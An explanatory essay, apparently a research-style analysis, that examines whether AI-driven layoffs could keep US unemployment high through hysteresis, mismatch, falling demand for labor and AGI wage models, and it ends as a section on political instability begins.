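So far AI seems to have slowed hiring more than it has caused layoffs. If that changed and two million Americans lost their jobs to AI every year, most of them would presumably find other work eventually. Unemployment would stay high after the layoffs stopped only if something had made it permanently harder to find work. The mechanisms that had this effect after factory closures may not apply to office work.

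### Two million layoffs a year

How far unemployment rises depends on how long people search:

extra unemployed = people displaced per month × average months of search

Two million layoffs a year is about 167,000 a month, in a labor force of about 171 million. The unemployment rate rises by about 0.4 percentage points if people search for four months on average, and by about 1.0 point if they search for ten. The table also shows how much of the increase remains after the layoffs stop, assuming a job seeker's monthly chance of finding work stays at 25 percent in the four-month case and 10 percent in the ten-month case.

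| Average search | Extra unemployed | Added to the unemployment rate | Left one year after the wave | Left two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 667,000 | 0.39 points | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 months | 1,667,000 | 0.97 points | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Two million more layoffs a year would raise the US total by only about 9 percent, because employers already lay off or dismiss about 1.8 million people a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026). It is also more than Goldman Sachs expects. Its economists have raised their forecast and now think AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers over a decade, or about 15 million people, an average of 1.5 million a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

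Even if displaced workers took ten months to find new jobs, that would only delay the recovery. The rise in unemployment would last only if slower job finding spread to people who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. Unemployment could also fall because people stopped looking for work. If one in ten displaced workers stopped working for good, five years of layoffs would remove a million people from the labor force, and none of them would count as unemployed.

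People who find new jobs may lose those to AI too. If half of them do, and the same happens with each later job, the number of layoffs would eventually double to four million a year. With ten-month searches, unemployment would be almost 2 percentage points higher for as long as this continued.

Early evidence on search times comes from Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman Sachs, who compared people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers. The first group took about a month longer to find work and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their job, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. In the example, an extra month of search adds only 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

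The 10-point gap is more worrying. If everyone's average search lengthened from four months to five, the share still searching after a year would rise only from 3 to 7 percent. So perhaps most people from exposed jobs find work about as fast as anyone else and a minority get stuck, although some may have found a job and lost it again. AI may not have caused these layoffs, since the comparison covers anyone who lost an exposed job.

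### Who could move to other work

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 US occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. Their adaptive capacity index combines four measures:

- typical savings, leaving out homes, cars and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those that other occupations need
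- how many jobs there are per square mile where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the occupations. A score of 75 means an occupation's average worker is better placed than 75 percent of American workers.

Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

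| Occupation | AI exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53 | 24 | 469,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82 | 29 | 53,000 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |

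The first four occupations in the table account for 5.5 million of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. About 86 percent of these workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Accountants and programmers have plenty of savings but score only moderately on capacity to adapt among exposed occupations, because their skills are specialized or they tend to be older.

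The index measures how much a layoff would hurt someone, not how long they would stay unemployed. People with savings can afford to search for longer. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches but didn't lead to noticeably better pay. A laid-off analyst with savings could therefore add more to the unemployment rate than a laid-off clerk who has to take the first job available.

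The measure of transferable skills has a bigger problem. For occupation *i*, it is

*Tᵢ* = Σ *Eⱼ*(1 + *gⱼ*)*sᵢⱼ* / Σ *Eⱼ*(1 + *gⱼ*)

*Eⱼ* is the number of people who work in another occupation *j*, *gⱼ* is that occupation's officially projected growth over ten years, and *sᵢⱼ* is how similar the two occupations' skills are. Suppose an analyst could move into only two occupations, which are the same size and not expected to grow. One is another office job, with a similarity of 0.9, and the other is a trade, with a similarity of 0.3. The analyst's score is 0.6. If AI eliminates the other office job as well, the score falls to 0.3.

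The official projections may not capture this. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index is most informative when displacement is fairly isolated, and that if AI hits related occupations at the same time, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics. It is therefore safer to describe laid-off analysts as "well placed" if they number a few thousand than if they number a few million.

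### The expert part and the routine part

AI will often take over only part of a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on workers depends on which part. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. Automating the easy tasks leaves harder work that fewer people qualify for, so pay rises. Pay falls when machines take over the tasks that need the most training, because more people then qualify for the job.

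Software took over basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with problems that require judgment. It also took over the pricing and stock records that had made inventory clerks hard to replace, leaving them with counting and shelving. Pay in the table is typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
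| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They also found that occupations that lost tasks overall shrank, however difficult those tasks were. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became more productive and customers did not want enough extra bookkeeping to keep as many clerks employed.

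Automation is more likely to cause hysteresis, through skill obsolescence, when it removes an occupation's easy tasks than when it removes the expert ones. If routine bookkeeping is automated, clerks who were good at it but cannot do the harder work have to leave the occupation, and their experience counts for little elsewhere. When automation removes the expert tasks, experienced workers lose pay but the jobs still exist, so unemployment need not rise unless people hold out for their old wage.

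The same task can be expert work for one person and routine for another. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of basic programming, which is a chore for senior software engineers but the main skill of junior ones. They predict that AI will raise senior engineers' pay, lower juniors' pay, and possibly increase the number of juniors.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, according to a Stanford estimate that Lichtenberg cites. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautions that this kind of gap shrinks after accounting for education. The loss of tasks may be reducing demand for juniors by more than easier work increases their supply.

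Evidence from earlier technologies strongly supports the idea that skills become obsolete, because displaced workers lost the most where employers' software requirements had changed fastest. Earlier Goldman Sachs research, reported by Fortune, found that people displaced by technology took a pay cut on average more than 3 percent larger than other displaced workers, mainly because they moved down to more routine work. Office skills may transfer more easily than knowledge of one plant's machines, but software can also make them obsolete in every firm at once. Employers can prevent some of the damage by retraining people before they lose their jobs. In a New York Fed survey that Ahn and Carollo cite, firms were more likely to retrain workers in exposed occupations than to lay them off.

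### Skill decay and gaps in a résumé

Skill decay would matter if a few months of unemployment made office workers worse at their work. General abilities such as arithmetic and memory do not seem to decline that fast. But someone who has been out of work for a year may never have used the software that employers now expect, which would look like skill decay even though the person has forgotten nothing.

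Researchers could distinguish skill decay from obsolescence by comparing people laid off from the same occupation. If pay falls more for those who were unemployed longer, even when the tools have not changed, their skills have probably decayed. If, among people with equally short gaps, pay falls more for those laid off after a major change in tools, obsolescence is the likelier cause.

Screening only works as a mechanism if employers treat a long gap in employment as a bad sign. It could matter more for office jobs than for factory jobs because it's hard to judge an analyst's or a manager's work before hiring one. However, the two main résumé experiments included office jobs and reached opposite results. A gap should also be weaker evidence about the applicant if everyone knows that AI has led to layoffs.

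Long-term unemployment has been rising among experienced graduates. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that 29 percent of unemployed midcareer workers with at least four years of college had been searching for six months or more, up from 22 percent in 2018–19. That share was also higher than at a comparable point after the Great Recession, which was not true of other groups.

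Screening would produce this pattern, but so would a general slowdown in hiring. If every unemployed graduate had the same chance of finding work each month, regardless of how long they had searched, a fall in that chance from 22 to 19 percent would be enough to explain the whole increase. A new résumé experiment could vary the length of the employment gap and the applicant's experience with AI tools, and compare occupations exposed to AI with others.

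### Missing first jobs

Professionals usually learn by doing simple work for someone more senior. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points out that junior roles often consist of routine research, analysis and writing that AI can now largely do. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately and can still recruit experienced people from other firms, but if every firm does this, they will eventually run short of experienced people to recruit.

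A profession of 40,000 people with 40-year careers would normally hire 1,000 beginners a year. If it hired only 500 a year for five years, 2,500 people would never start. Fifteen years after hiring returned to normal, the profession would have only half the usual number of people with 15 to 20 years of experience.

That shortage would not necessarily raise unemployment, since the 2,500 would probably be doing something else, but it would if firms had vacancies that only experienced people could fill and new graduates could not get the experience. Evidence of this would be rising pay and unfilled vacancies for experienced staff while employment of recent graduates falls. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen, and unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. AI may explain only part of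 that rise, and Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase when they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Experienced staff are not yet clearly in short supply.

Factories also trained beginners, but a production worker could often become fully productive much faster than a lawyer. Autor and Thompson expect that if experienced workers are valuable enough, other ways of learning will eventually replace the missing jobs, as medical residencies, legal clerkships, apprenticeships and flight simulators already do in some occupations. This is plausible, but someone has to pay for the training. The shortage of experienced workers might also never matter if AI can do the senior work by the time the shortage arrives.

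### Mismatch by occupation and pay

Employers have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts, while data center construction has created 319,000 jobs, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The new jobs outnumber the cuts, but few laid-off secretaries can become electricians within a few months. The mismatch between workers and jobs lasts if the growing occupations need skills, licenses or physical abilities that displaced office workers lack and are slow to acquire.

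Pay can be as big an obstacle as skill. A former factory worker who took a job in a shop usually earned less, and an accountant who made the same move would lose far more. Of the long-serving workers who lost full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, compared with 62 percent in the previous survey. Lichtenberg takes these figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and they cover layoffs for all reasons.

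Displaced graduates may lose more than less educated workers. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which displacement cut wages by 20 percent for people with a bachelor's degree and by 3 percent for high school dropouts, but also a Swedish study in which more educated workers lost less. In other research they cite, displaced workers recovered fully within seven years if they moved into jobs requiring more skill, but never did if they moved into jobs requiring less.

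If mismatch is growing, some occupations should have unfilled vacancies and rising pay while former office workers keep searching. Vacancies per job seeker are still higher for exposed workers than for others, which is evidence against a simple shortage of suitable jobs. But the ratio for exposed workers has been below its pre-pandemic level since 2023, while the ratio for less exposed workers has mostly recovered, according to Ahn and Carollo.

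### Concentration in place

Factory closures did lasting local damage partly because so many people in one town lost the same kind of job. Vulnerable office jobs are spread far more evenly. In 90 percent of the 927 American cities and towns that Manning and Aguirre studied, these jobs made up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of employment.

The highest shares, up to 6.9 percent, are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming; state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky; and some small towns in the Southwest. The universities and state governments there employ many clerks and are unlikely to shut down as a furniture factory might. San Jose's share is only 2.9 percent, but it has unusually many exposed workers with high adaptive capacity. If AI eliminated many software jobs, San Jose's restaurants and builders would lose customers, much as businesses in factory towns did.

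If job losses are spread evenly across a country, displaced workers cannot escape them by moving to another city. Researchers could detect local damage by repeating the China shock studies with AI adoption in place of imports, but they would need national data or comparisons between countries to detect a slump that is the same everywhere.

### Bargaining power and licenses

Few American office workers have a union that could keep outsiders from being hired, as the insider-outsider theory describes. Pay still grows faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the gap has narrowed, so insiders do not seem to be pushing wages up. The theory might apply better in countries where unions negotiate pay for office workers.

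Licensed professions have a different kind of power, because they can restrict who may do the work. Autor and Thompson expect AI to help nurse practitioners and physician assistants make diagnoses that only doctors make now. This could raise these workers' pay and improve patients' access to care, though Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist. If the guilds succeed, they will block some of the jobs that AI could have opened to people with less training.

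Most licensing rules are decades old, so the unemployment they cause is structural. Licensing would contribute to hysteresis only if professions responded to AI by tightening the rules and kept them tight afterwards, as European governments did with firing rules in the 1970s. There is no direct evidence yet that licensing is making AI displacement last longer. US states set different limits on what nurse practitioners may do, so researchers could check whether states with looser rules create more jobs as AI diagnosis spreads.

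### Early retirement

Older workers are much less likely to return to work after a layoff. Lichtenberg cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. Some of the older group would have retired soon anyway. Mei also found an age gap among people who lost AI-exposed jobs. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer.

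Office work is easier on the body than mining or assembly, so fewer people should need disability benefits, and more could keep working into their late sixties. But better-paid office workers have more savings, and some can afford to retire early if the only jobs available pay badly. The loss of employment is less harmful if they are content to retire. Chan and colleagues found that people who retire by choice are generally satisfied with their lives, unlike people who lose a job.

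The measure to watch is labor force participation among people over 50 whose last job was exposed to AI. Among displaced workers overall, the share leaving the labor force has not yet changed much. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), 17.0 percent of the displaced men and 14.3 percent of the displaced women had left the labor force, about the same as two years earlier.

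### When the next job changes too

Retraining pays only if the new job lasts long enough for the worker to recover the cost. A laid-off clerk might have the choice of earning $30,000 a year now or taking a two-year course with fees of $10,000 and then earning $45,000. The course costs $70,000, including two years of lost pay, and raises earnings by $15,000 a year, so the clerk breaks even after four years and eight months in the new job. If AI takes over that job after three years, the clerk has lost $25,000 by retraining. A 60-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would lose the same amount even if the job were safe.

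How long a new skill stays useful depends on the pace of AI progress. Autor and Thompson note that in chess and Go, people working with machines briefly beat both people and machines working alone, until human help no longer improved the machines' play. They suggest that customer service may now be following the same path. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. A 30-year-old choosing a new career has to plan beyond 2050.

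The same occupation can change more than once. Amazon's software made warehouse work simpler and helped create many jobs that needed little training. The company now plans to replace more than half a million of these jobs with robots over the coming decades, and the remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid. People who took warehouse work after losing another job might have to find new work again.

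Layoffs may also come in bursts, because firms tend to automate when business is bad. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Lichtenberg reports that employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If half of Goldman's 15 million displaced workers lost their jobs during a single two-year recession and took ten months on average to find new ones, the unemployment rate would be about 1.7 percentage points higher by the end of the recession. Searches would probably take longer than that, since so many people would be looking for work at once.

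### AI as a teacher and matchmaker

AI may also shorten the time it takes to train for a new job. Autor and Thompson cite research in which an AI tool helped inexperienced customer service agents become skilled sooner. If AI cut the clerk's two-year course to one year at half the fees, the break-even time would fall from four years and eight months to two years and four months. Retraining would then make sense for older people and for jobs that may not last.

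AI could also let people without much training do work that used to require it, and help them find employers who need skills they did not know were useful. In one recent model that Ahn and Carollo cite, AI reduces wage inequality by opening jobs to lower-skilled workers. However, if AI can teach someone a job in a few weeks, it may soon be able to do that job itself. The evidence on training is better than the evidence on matching workers to employers, but it comes from people who already had jobs. If AI did speed up reemployment, job-finding rates should rise first among displaced workers who use it, but Mei's figures show no sign of that so far.

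### How strong is the evidence?

The case is strongest for skill obsolescence and mismatch, because both have followed earlier technologies and neither requires jobs to be concentrated in a few towns. The ranking of the other mechanisms is less certain.

| | Mechanism | Evidence from earlier shocks | Evidence from AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill obsolescence and mismatch | Strong | Longer searches after losing an exposed job |
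| 2 | Early retirement and withdrawal | Strong | No increase among displaced workers |
| 3 | Missing first jobs | Strong for pay, mixed for employment | Fewer young people in exposed jobs and higher unemployment among new graduates, which AI may only partly explain |
| 4 | Screening | Mixed | More long-term unemployment among graduates, which has other possible causes |
| 5 | Concentration in place | Strong | Vulnerable jobs are widely spread |
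| 6 | Skill decay | Weak for general abilities, better for teaching | None |
| 7 | Bargaining power and licenses | Weak | None, and pay growth points the other way |

Withdrawal from the labor force is the hardest mechanism to judge this early. The survey of displaced workers takes place only every two years, and the latest one covers layoffs up to December 2025, before much of the recent growth in what AI can do.

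## Could unemployment stay high because demand for human work itself falls?

A permanent fall in demand for human work could keep unemployment high even without hysteresis. But it would not necessarily reduce the number of jobs, because employers may still want to hire everyone at lower pay.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Suppose a town has 100 clerks who each earn $25 an hour, and AI takes over part of their work. Employers would still hire all 100 at $18 an hour, but four fewer for every dollar above that. How many clerks keep their jobs depends on whether pay can fall and whether they will accept less.

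| | Hourly pay | Working | Unemployed | Outside the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $25.00 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay falls and everyone accepts it | $18.00 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay cannot fall below $22 | $22.00 | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Ten clerks refuse to work for less than $21 | $20.50 | 90 | 0 | 10 |

If everyone accepts the pay cut, the clerks are much poorer but nobody is out of work. If a minimum wage, a union contract or a custom against cutting pay holds the wage at $22, 16 people who would work for that wage can't find a job. In the last case, ten clerks leave the labor force, perhaps because they can retire or live on a partner's income. The clerks' combined pay falls by about the same amount in all three cases, from $2,500 an hour to between $1,800 and $1,850.

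Some of these obstacles to lower pay last longer than others. A minimum wage that rises with prices could keep people unemployed indefinitely, but it mostly affects low-paid jobs. For office workers, employers' reluctance to cut pay probably matters more, and inflation gradually reduces the real value of their pay anyway. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a wage frozen at $25 will buy only as much as $18 does now after about eleven years. Frozen pay alone should therefore not make unemployment permanently higher after a single fall in demand, but unemployment could stay high if AI kept reducing the value of people's work faster than their pay adjusted.

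The lowest pay that people will accept can change too. If AI makes the economy much richer and some of the gains reach households as dividends or benefits, more people will be able to turn down low wages. Some will be glad to stop working, while others will stop only because nobody offers them a decent job.

### When machines can do every task

Several economists have modeled what would happen to pay if AI could eventually do everything people do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, machines can do more of these tasks. The economy needs all the tasks done, so the ones only people can do become more valuable, provided there are enough machines to do the rest.

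Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *L* the number of workers, and *K* the amount of machinery, measured by how many workers it could replace. In the basic model, labor is scarce, and people earn more than it would cost to use a machine, as long as

Φ < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

In an economy with 100 workers and machinery that can do the work of 300, machines can do at most 75 percent of the work. If AI suddenly becomes able to do 85 percent of tasks, the other 15 percent keep only 60 people busy. The remaining 40 have to compete with machines, which pulls everyone's pay down to what a machine costs. If firms then build enough machinery to do the work of 900 people, machines can do up to 90 percent of the work, and pay recovers. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, but once machines can do every task, no amount of investment makes labor scarce again.

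Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes them and adds some detail on timing.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete |
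| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Start to collapse in year 3 |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but some stay hard for a long time | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

None of these scenarios includes unemployment, because the model assumes that everyone works at whatever wage is offered. A forecast of mass unemployment would also need an assumption about what wages people would refuse. The burst of automation also illustrates that a collapse in demand for labor can be temporary. If people retired early during the collapse and stayed retired after wages recovered, the lasting loss of employment would be hysteresis.

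Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is less gloomy about pay. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it does not. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples of the first, and hospitality and the arts of the second. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. In the long run, the pay of people who compete with machines is

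wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to do the same work

If replacing an hour of an engineer's work takes computing power that would be worth $60 in other uses, the engineer can earn $60 an hour. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed and the value of each unit of computing stays the same, the engineer's pay drops to $30. Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but it pays less than the computing to replace them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

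Wages in this model never fall to zero, and on average they end up higher than before AGI. But they stop growing while the economy continues to grow with its computing power, so labor's share of total income approaches zero. The model gives little indication of when the economy would reach this point. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, all the computers together match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, although a machine may need far less computing power than a brain to do an office job.

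In both models, the cost of a machine that can do the same work eventually limits what people can earn. Whether that limit is above or below today's pay depends largely on how much computing it takes to replace a person, and nobody knows this for most jobs.

### New tasks and human services

In the past, new kinds of work replaced much of the work that machines took over. Korinek and Suh doubt that this must continue, because most new jobs combine old abilities in a new way. A prompt engineer, for example, writes instructions for an AI system, reads the output and decides whether to try again. If machines can already do each of these things, they can do the new job as well. New jobs would keep people employed only if they included work that machines still couldn't do or that customers wanted a person to do.

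In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar describes lasting human advantages as bottlenecks, or weak links, that maintain demand for labor. Restrepo instead expects firms to automate work that is essential to growth, because if only people could do it, its cost would keep rising as the rest of the economy expanded.

People could keep some jobs even if machines did them just as well or better, because customers may prefer a human nurse or waiter, and society may insist on human judges and priests. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. For example, say workers now receive $60 of every $100 of output. If output tripled to $300 and only a fifth of spending went to human work, they would still receive $60. If that share then held steady, their pay would grow with the economy.

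Restrepo doubts that people will insist on having humans do the work. He gives the example of an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. If patients would accept such a system at all, the cost of running it limits what human therapists can charge. The limit disappears only for work that customers would never accept from a machine, however good or cheap. So a mild preference for people isn't enough to keep wages rising in a growing economy, and it is hard to tell a mild preference from an absolute one before good machines are available.

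AI could also push people out of work without replacing them directly. *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force* (Leukhina, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes skilled workers extremely productive across much of the economy. Other workers would presumably have to compete with them, and their work might no longer pay enough to be worthwhile. Leukhina sees the recent rise in unemployment in occupations that use a lot of AI as a short-run effect of uncertainty, and withdrawal from the labor force as a possible long-run effect.

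### Barr's three scenarios

In a speech in February 2026, Barr, the Federal Reserve governor, described three ways AI could affect the economy.

In the first scenario, AI spreads gradually, perhaps a little faster than earlier technologies did. Unemployment may rise for a while because workers' skills don't match the available jobs, but many workers retrain, and real wages rise.

In Barr's second scenario, a "jobless boom", AI agents replace many professionals and service workers, and robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transportation. Most of the remaining jobs are in a few manual or highly skilled trades, or in roles where customers want a human. Layoffs rise sharply at first, and labor force participation then declines as a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable".

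In the third scenario, AI progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or money, and the main danger is financial. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If a crash led to a recession, people would lose jobs because AI had fallen short of expectations, and any lasting rise in unemployment would have to come from hysteresis.

Barr warned that a permanent fall in demand for many jobs could mean higher unemployment even in a healthy economy. This would happen only if pay did not fall far enough to keep everyone employed, and Barr said interest rates could not fix this kind of unemployment. His base case is still a short disruption, after which new jobs appear and real wages rise, and he thought the evidence so far fit the gradual scenario best.

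### Long-range forecasts

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, projects that mismatch between workers and jobs will raise US unemployment by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points by 2040. The highest figure assumes that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them. Under that assumption, the combined unemployment rate in information, finance and professional services triples to 12 percent by 2032, while unemployment in construction and health care stays below 5 percent. Of the 5.6 million jobs lost by 2040, AI accounts for only about 2 million, or a little over 1 percent of the labor force. Aging and low immigration account for the rest, and structural unemployment rises in the model even without AI.

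The projection also assumes that immigration stays at its low 2025 level and that labor force participation does not change among people under 65. Under the second assumption, a 58-year-old analyst who would in reality give up and retire remains in the labor force, so the model probably overstates the rise in unemployment and leaves out withdrawal altogether.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast unemployment and participation separately. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, and 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave a best guess and a forecast for a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as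 people do. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050.

| | Unemployment, best guess | Unemployment, rapid AI | Participation, best guess | Participation, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5% | 6% | 58% | 55% |
| AI specialists | 5% | 8% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 5% | 6% | 58% | 55% |

Labor force participation was about 62 percent in early 2026. The economists expected it to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even if AI progress was slow, mainly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues treat the further 4.2-point drop in the rapid scenario as the effect of AI. Among 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. Because this estimate is the difference between two scenarios, it depends on the slow scenario capturing everything other than AI. The Congressional Budget Office, which also takes aging into account, expects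 participation of about 62 percent in the late 2040s.

The economists' forecasts also show where the missing workers would go. Out of every 100 adults, about 56 would have jobs in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 52 if it was rapid. More than nine-tenths of that difference consists of people outside the labor force, and the rest are unemployed. (This calculation combines medians from separate questions, so it is only approximate.)

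These forecasts fall well short of a collapse in wages. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected labor's share of output to fall to 45 percent by 2050, compared with 50 percent in their best guess, but they also expected the economy to be about 25 percent larger. Together, these figures imply that workers as a group would earn about 13 percent more, even though there would be fewer of them. The economists expected care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labor force, while the general public, who would be the customers for this work, expected them to shrink to 42 percent.

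The economists may be underestimating how different the rapid scenario would be. Many relied on past growth rates and on how slowly earlier technologies spread, which are weaker guides to machines that can do most human work. They gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance, and AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. They were also very unsure of their answers, and their combined forecasts implied about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45 percent in the rapid scenario.

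More information about AI progress would not settle the disagreement. Karger and colleagues calculated that whether AI progress was rapid accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance in experts' forecasts of unemployment in 2050, and about 4 percent for labor force participation. Most of the rest came from uncertainty about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI.

### Models with fixed wages

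Two recent models produce large job losses by assuming that wages adjust too little or not at all. They help explain particular mechanisms, but they don't predict how high unemployment will go.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people. The AI systems can apply to several firms at once and never tire of searching. Adding them raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when an AI worker costs 70 percent of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs as much as a person. The increase is smaller with cheaper AI because firms expand and people get some of the new positions. More expensive AI still fills vacancies, because it reaches them sooner than people do, but firms create fewer of them.

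The 4.1-point increase shrinks to 0.3 points if price cuts attract many more customers and grows to 7.2 points if they attract few. The simulation also fixes wages, so people can't get jobs by accepting lower pay. Even without AI, the firms offer only about 250 positions for 300 people, which leaves at least a sixth of the people unemployed. Fofanah acknowledges that the simulation does not produce estimates for real labor markets.

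Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why firms might automate more than is good even for their own profits. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings. The worker then spends less, but most of that loss falls on other firms. If *s* is the saving per task, *d* the spending lost per displaced worker, *N* the number of competing firms and *k* a measure of how quickly automation gets harder, then the share of tasks automated is

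what each firm chooses = (*s* − *d*/*N*) / *k*

what would maximize their joint profits = (*s* − *d*) / *k*

Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI costs $30 for the same work, so the saving, *s*, is $70. Displaced workers replace 30 percent of their lost income and would have spent half of the rest on this industry's products, so the industry's lost sales, *d*, are $35. With ten firms and *k* at $100, each firm automates 66.5 percent of its tasks because it wouldn't gain by automating less on its own. All ten would earn more if they all stopped at 35 percent.

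The trap depends on displaced workers not recovering their income. If they all found equally good jobs, *d* would be zero and there would be no excess automation. The model therefore assumes lasting income losses and shows how competition makes them worse. The basic version also assumes that business owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products and that wages are fixed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that flexible wages delay the problem but don't eliminate it.

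### Why the unemployment rate could look normal

A slow decline in demand for labor could do a lot of damage without visibly raising unemployment. Suppose that each year 0.5 percent of the labor force lose their jobs for good, search for six months and then give up. At any time, this would add only 0.25 percentage points to the unemployment rate, too little to notice among its usual fluctuations. But after 20 years nearly a tenth of the labor force would have left, and participation would have fallen from 62 to about 56 percent. The China shock had a similar effect in exposed areas, where more people left the labor force than became unemployed.

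Shorter hours can also keep a fall in demand for work from showing up in the unemployment rate. In the town with 100 clerks, employers who had to pay $22 an hour wanted only 84 full-time workers. If they instead kept all 100 and cut the working week from 40 hours to 33.6, unemployment would be zero. The unemployment rate would also leave out pay cuts and young people who stayed in education because they saw no point in looking for a job.

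Participation can also fall for harmless reasons, such as aging or people choosing more leisure because they are richer. One economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues thought AI might make society so wealthy that people would prefer not to work. Others expected people to drop out involuntarily as their skills became obsolete. Pay can help distinguish voluntary from involuntary exits. It should rise if people leave because they no longer need the money, since employers have to compete for those who remain, but fall or at least grow more slowly if people leave because employers want less human work.

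Average pay is a poor guide to demand for human work because it rises when low-paid workers drop out. If half the workers earn $20 an hour and half earn $40, the average is $30. If everyone's pay then falls by 10 percent, the average drops to $27. But if half of the lower-paid group also leave, the average returns to $30, which hides the pay cut. Better measures are pay within occupations, or the earnings of the same people over time, including those who have stopped working.

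## Does lasting job loss destabilize politics?

The unemployment rate can look normal even when many people have taken worse jobs or stopped looking for work. Those people can still vote, and if enough of them are angry, politics might become less stable. Voters could turn to radical parties and stop trusting the government, people could riot, or democratic government could break down.

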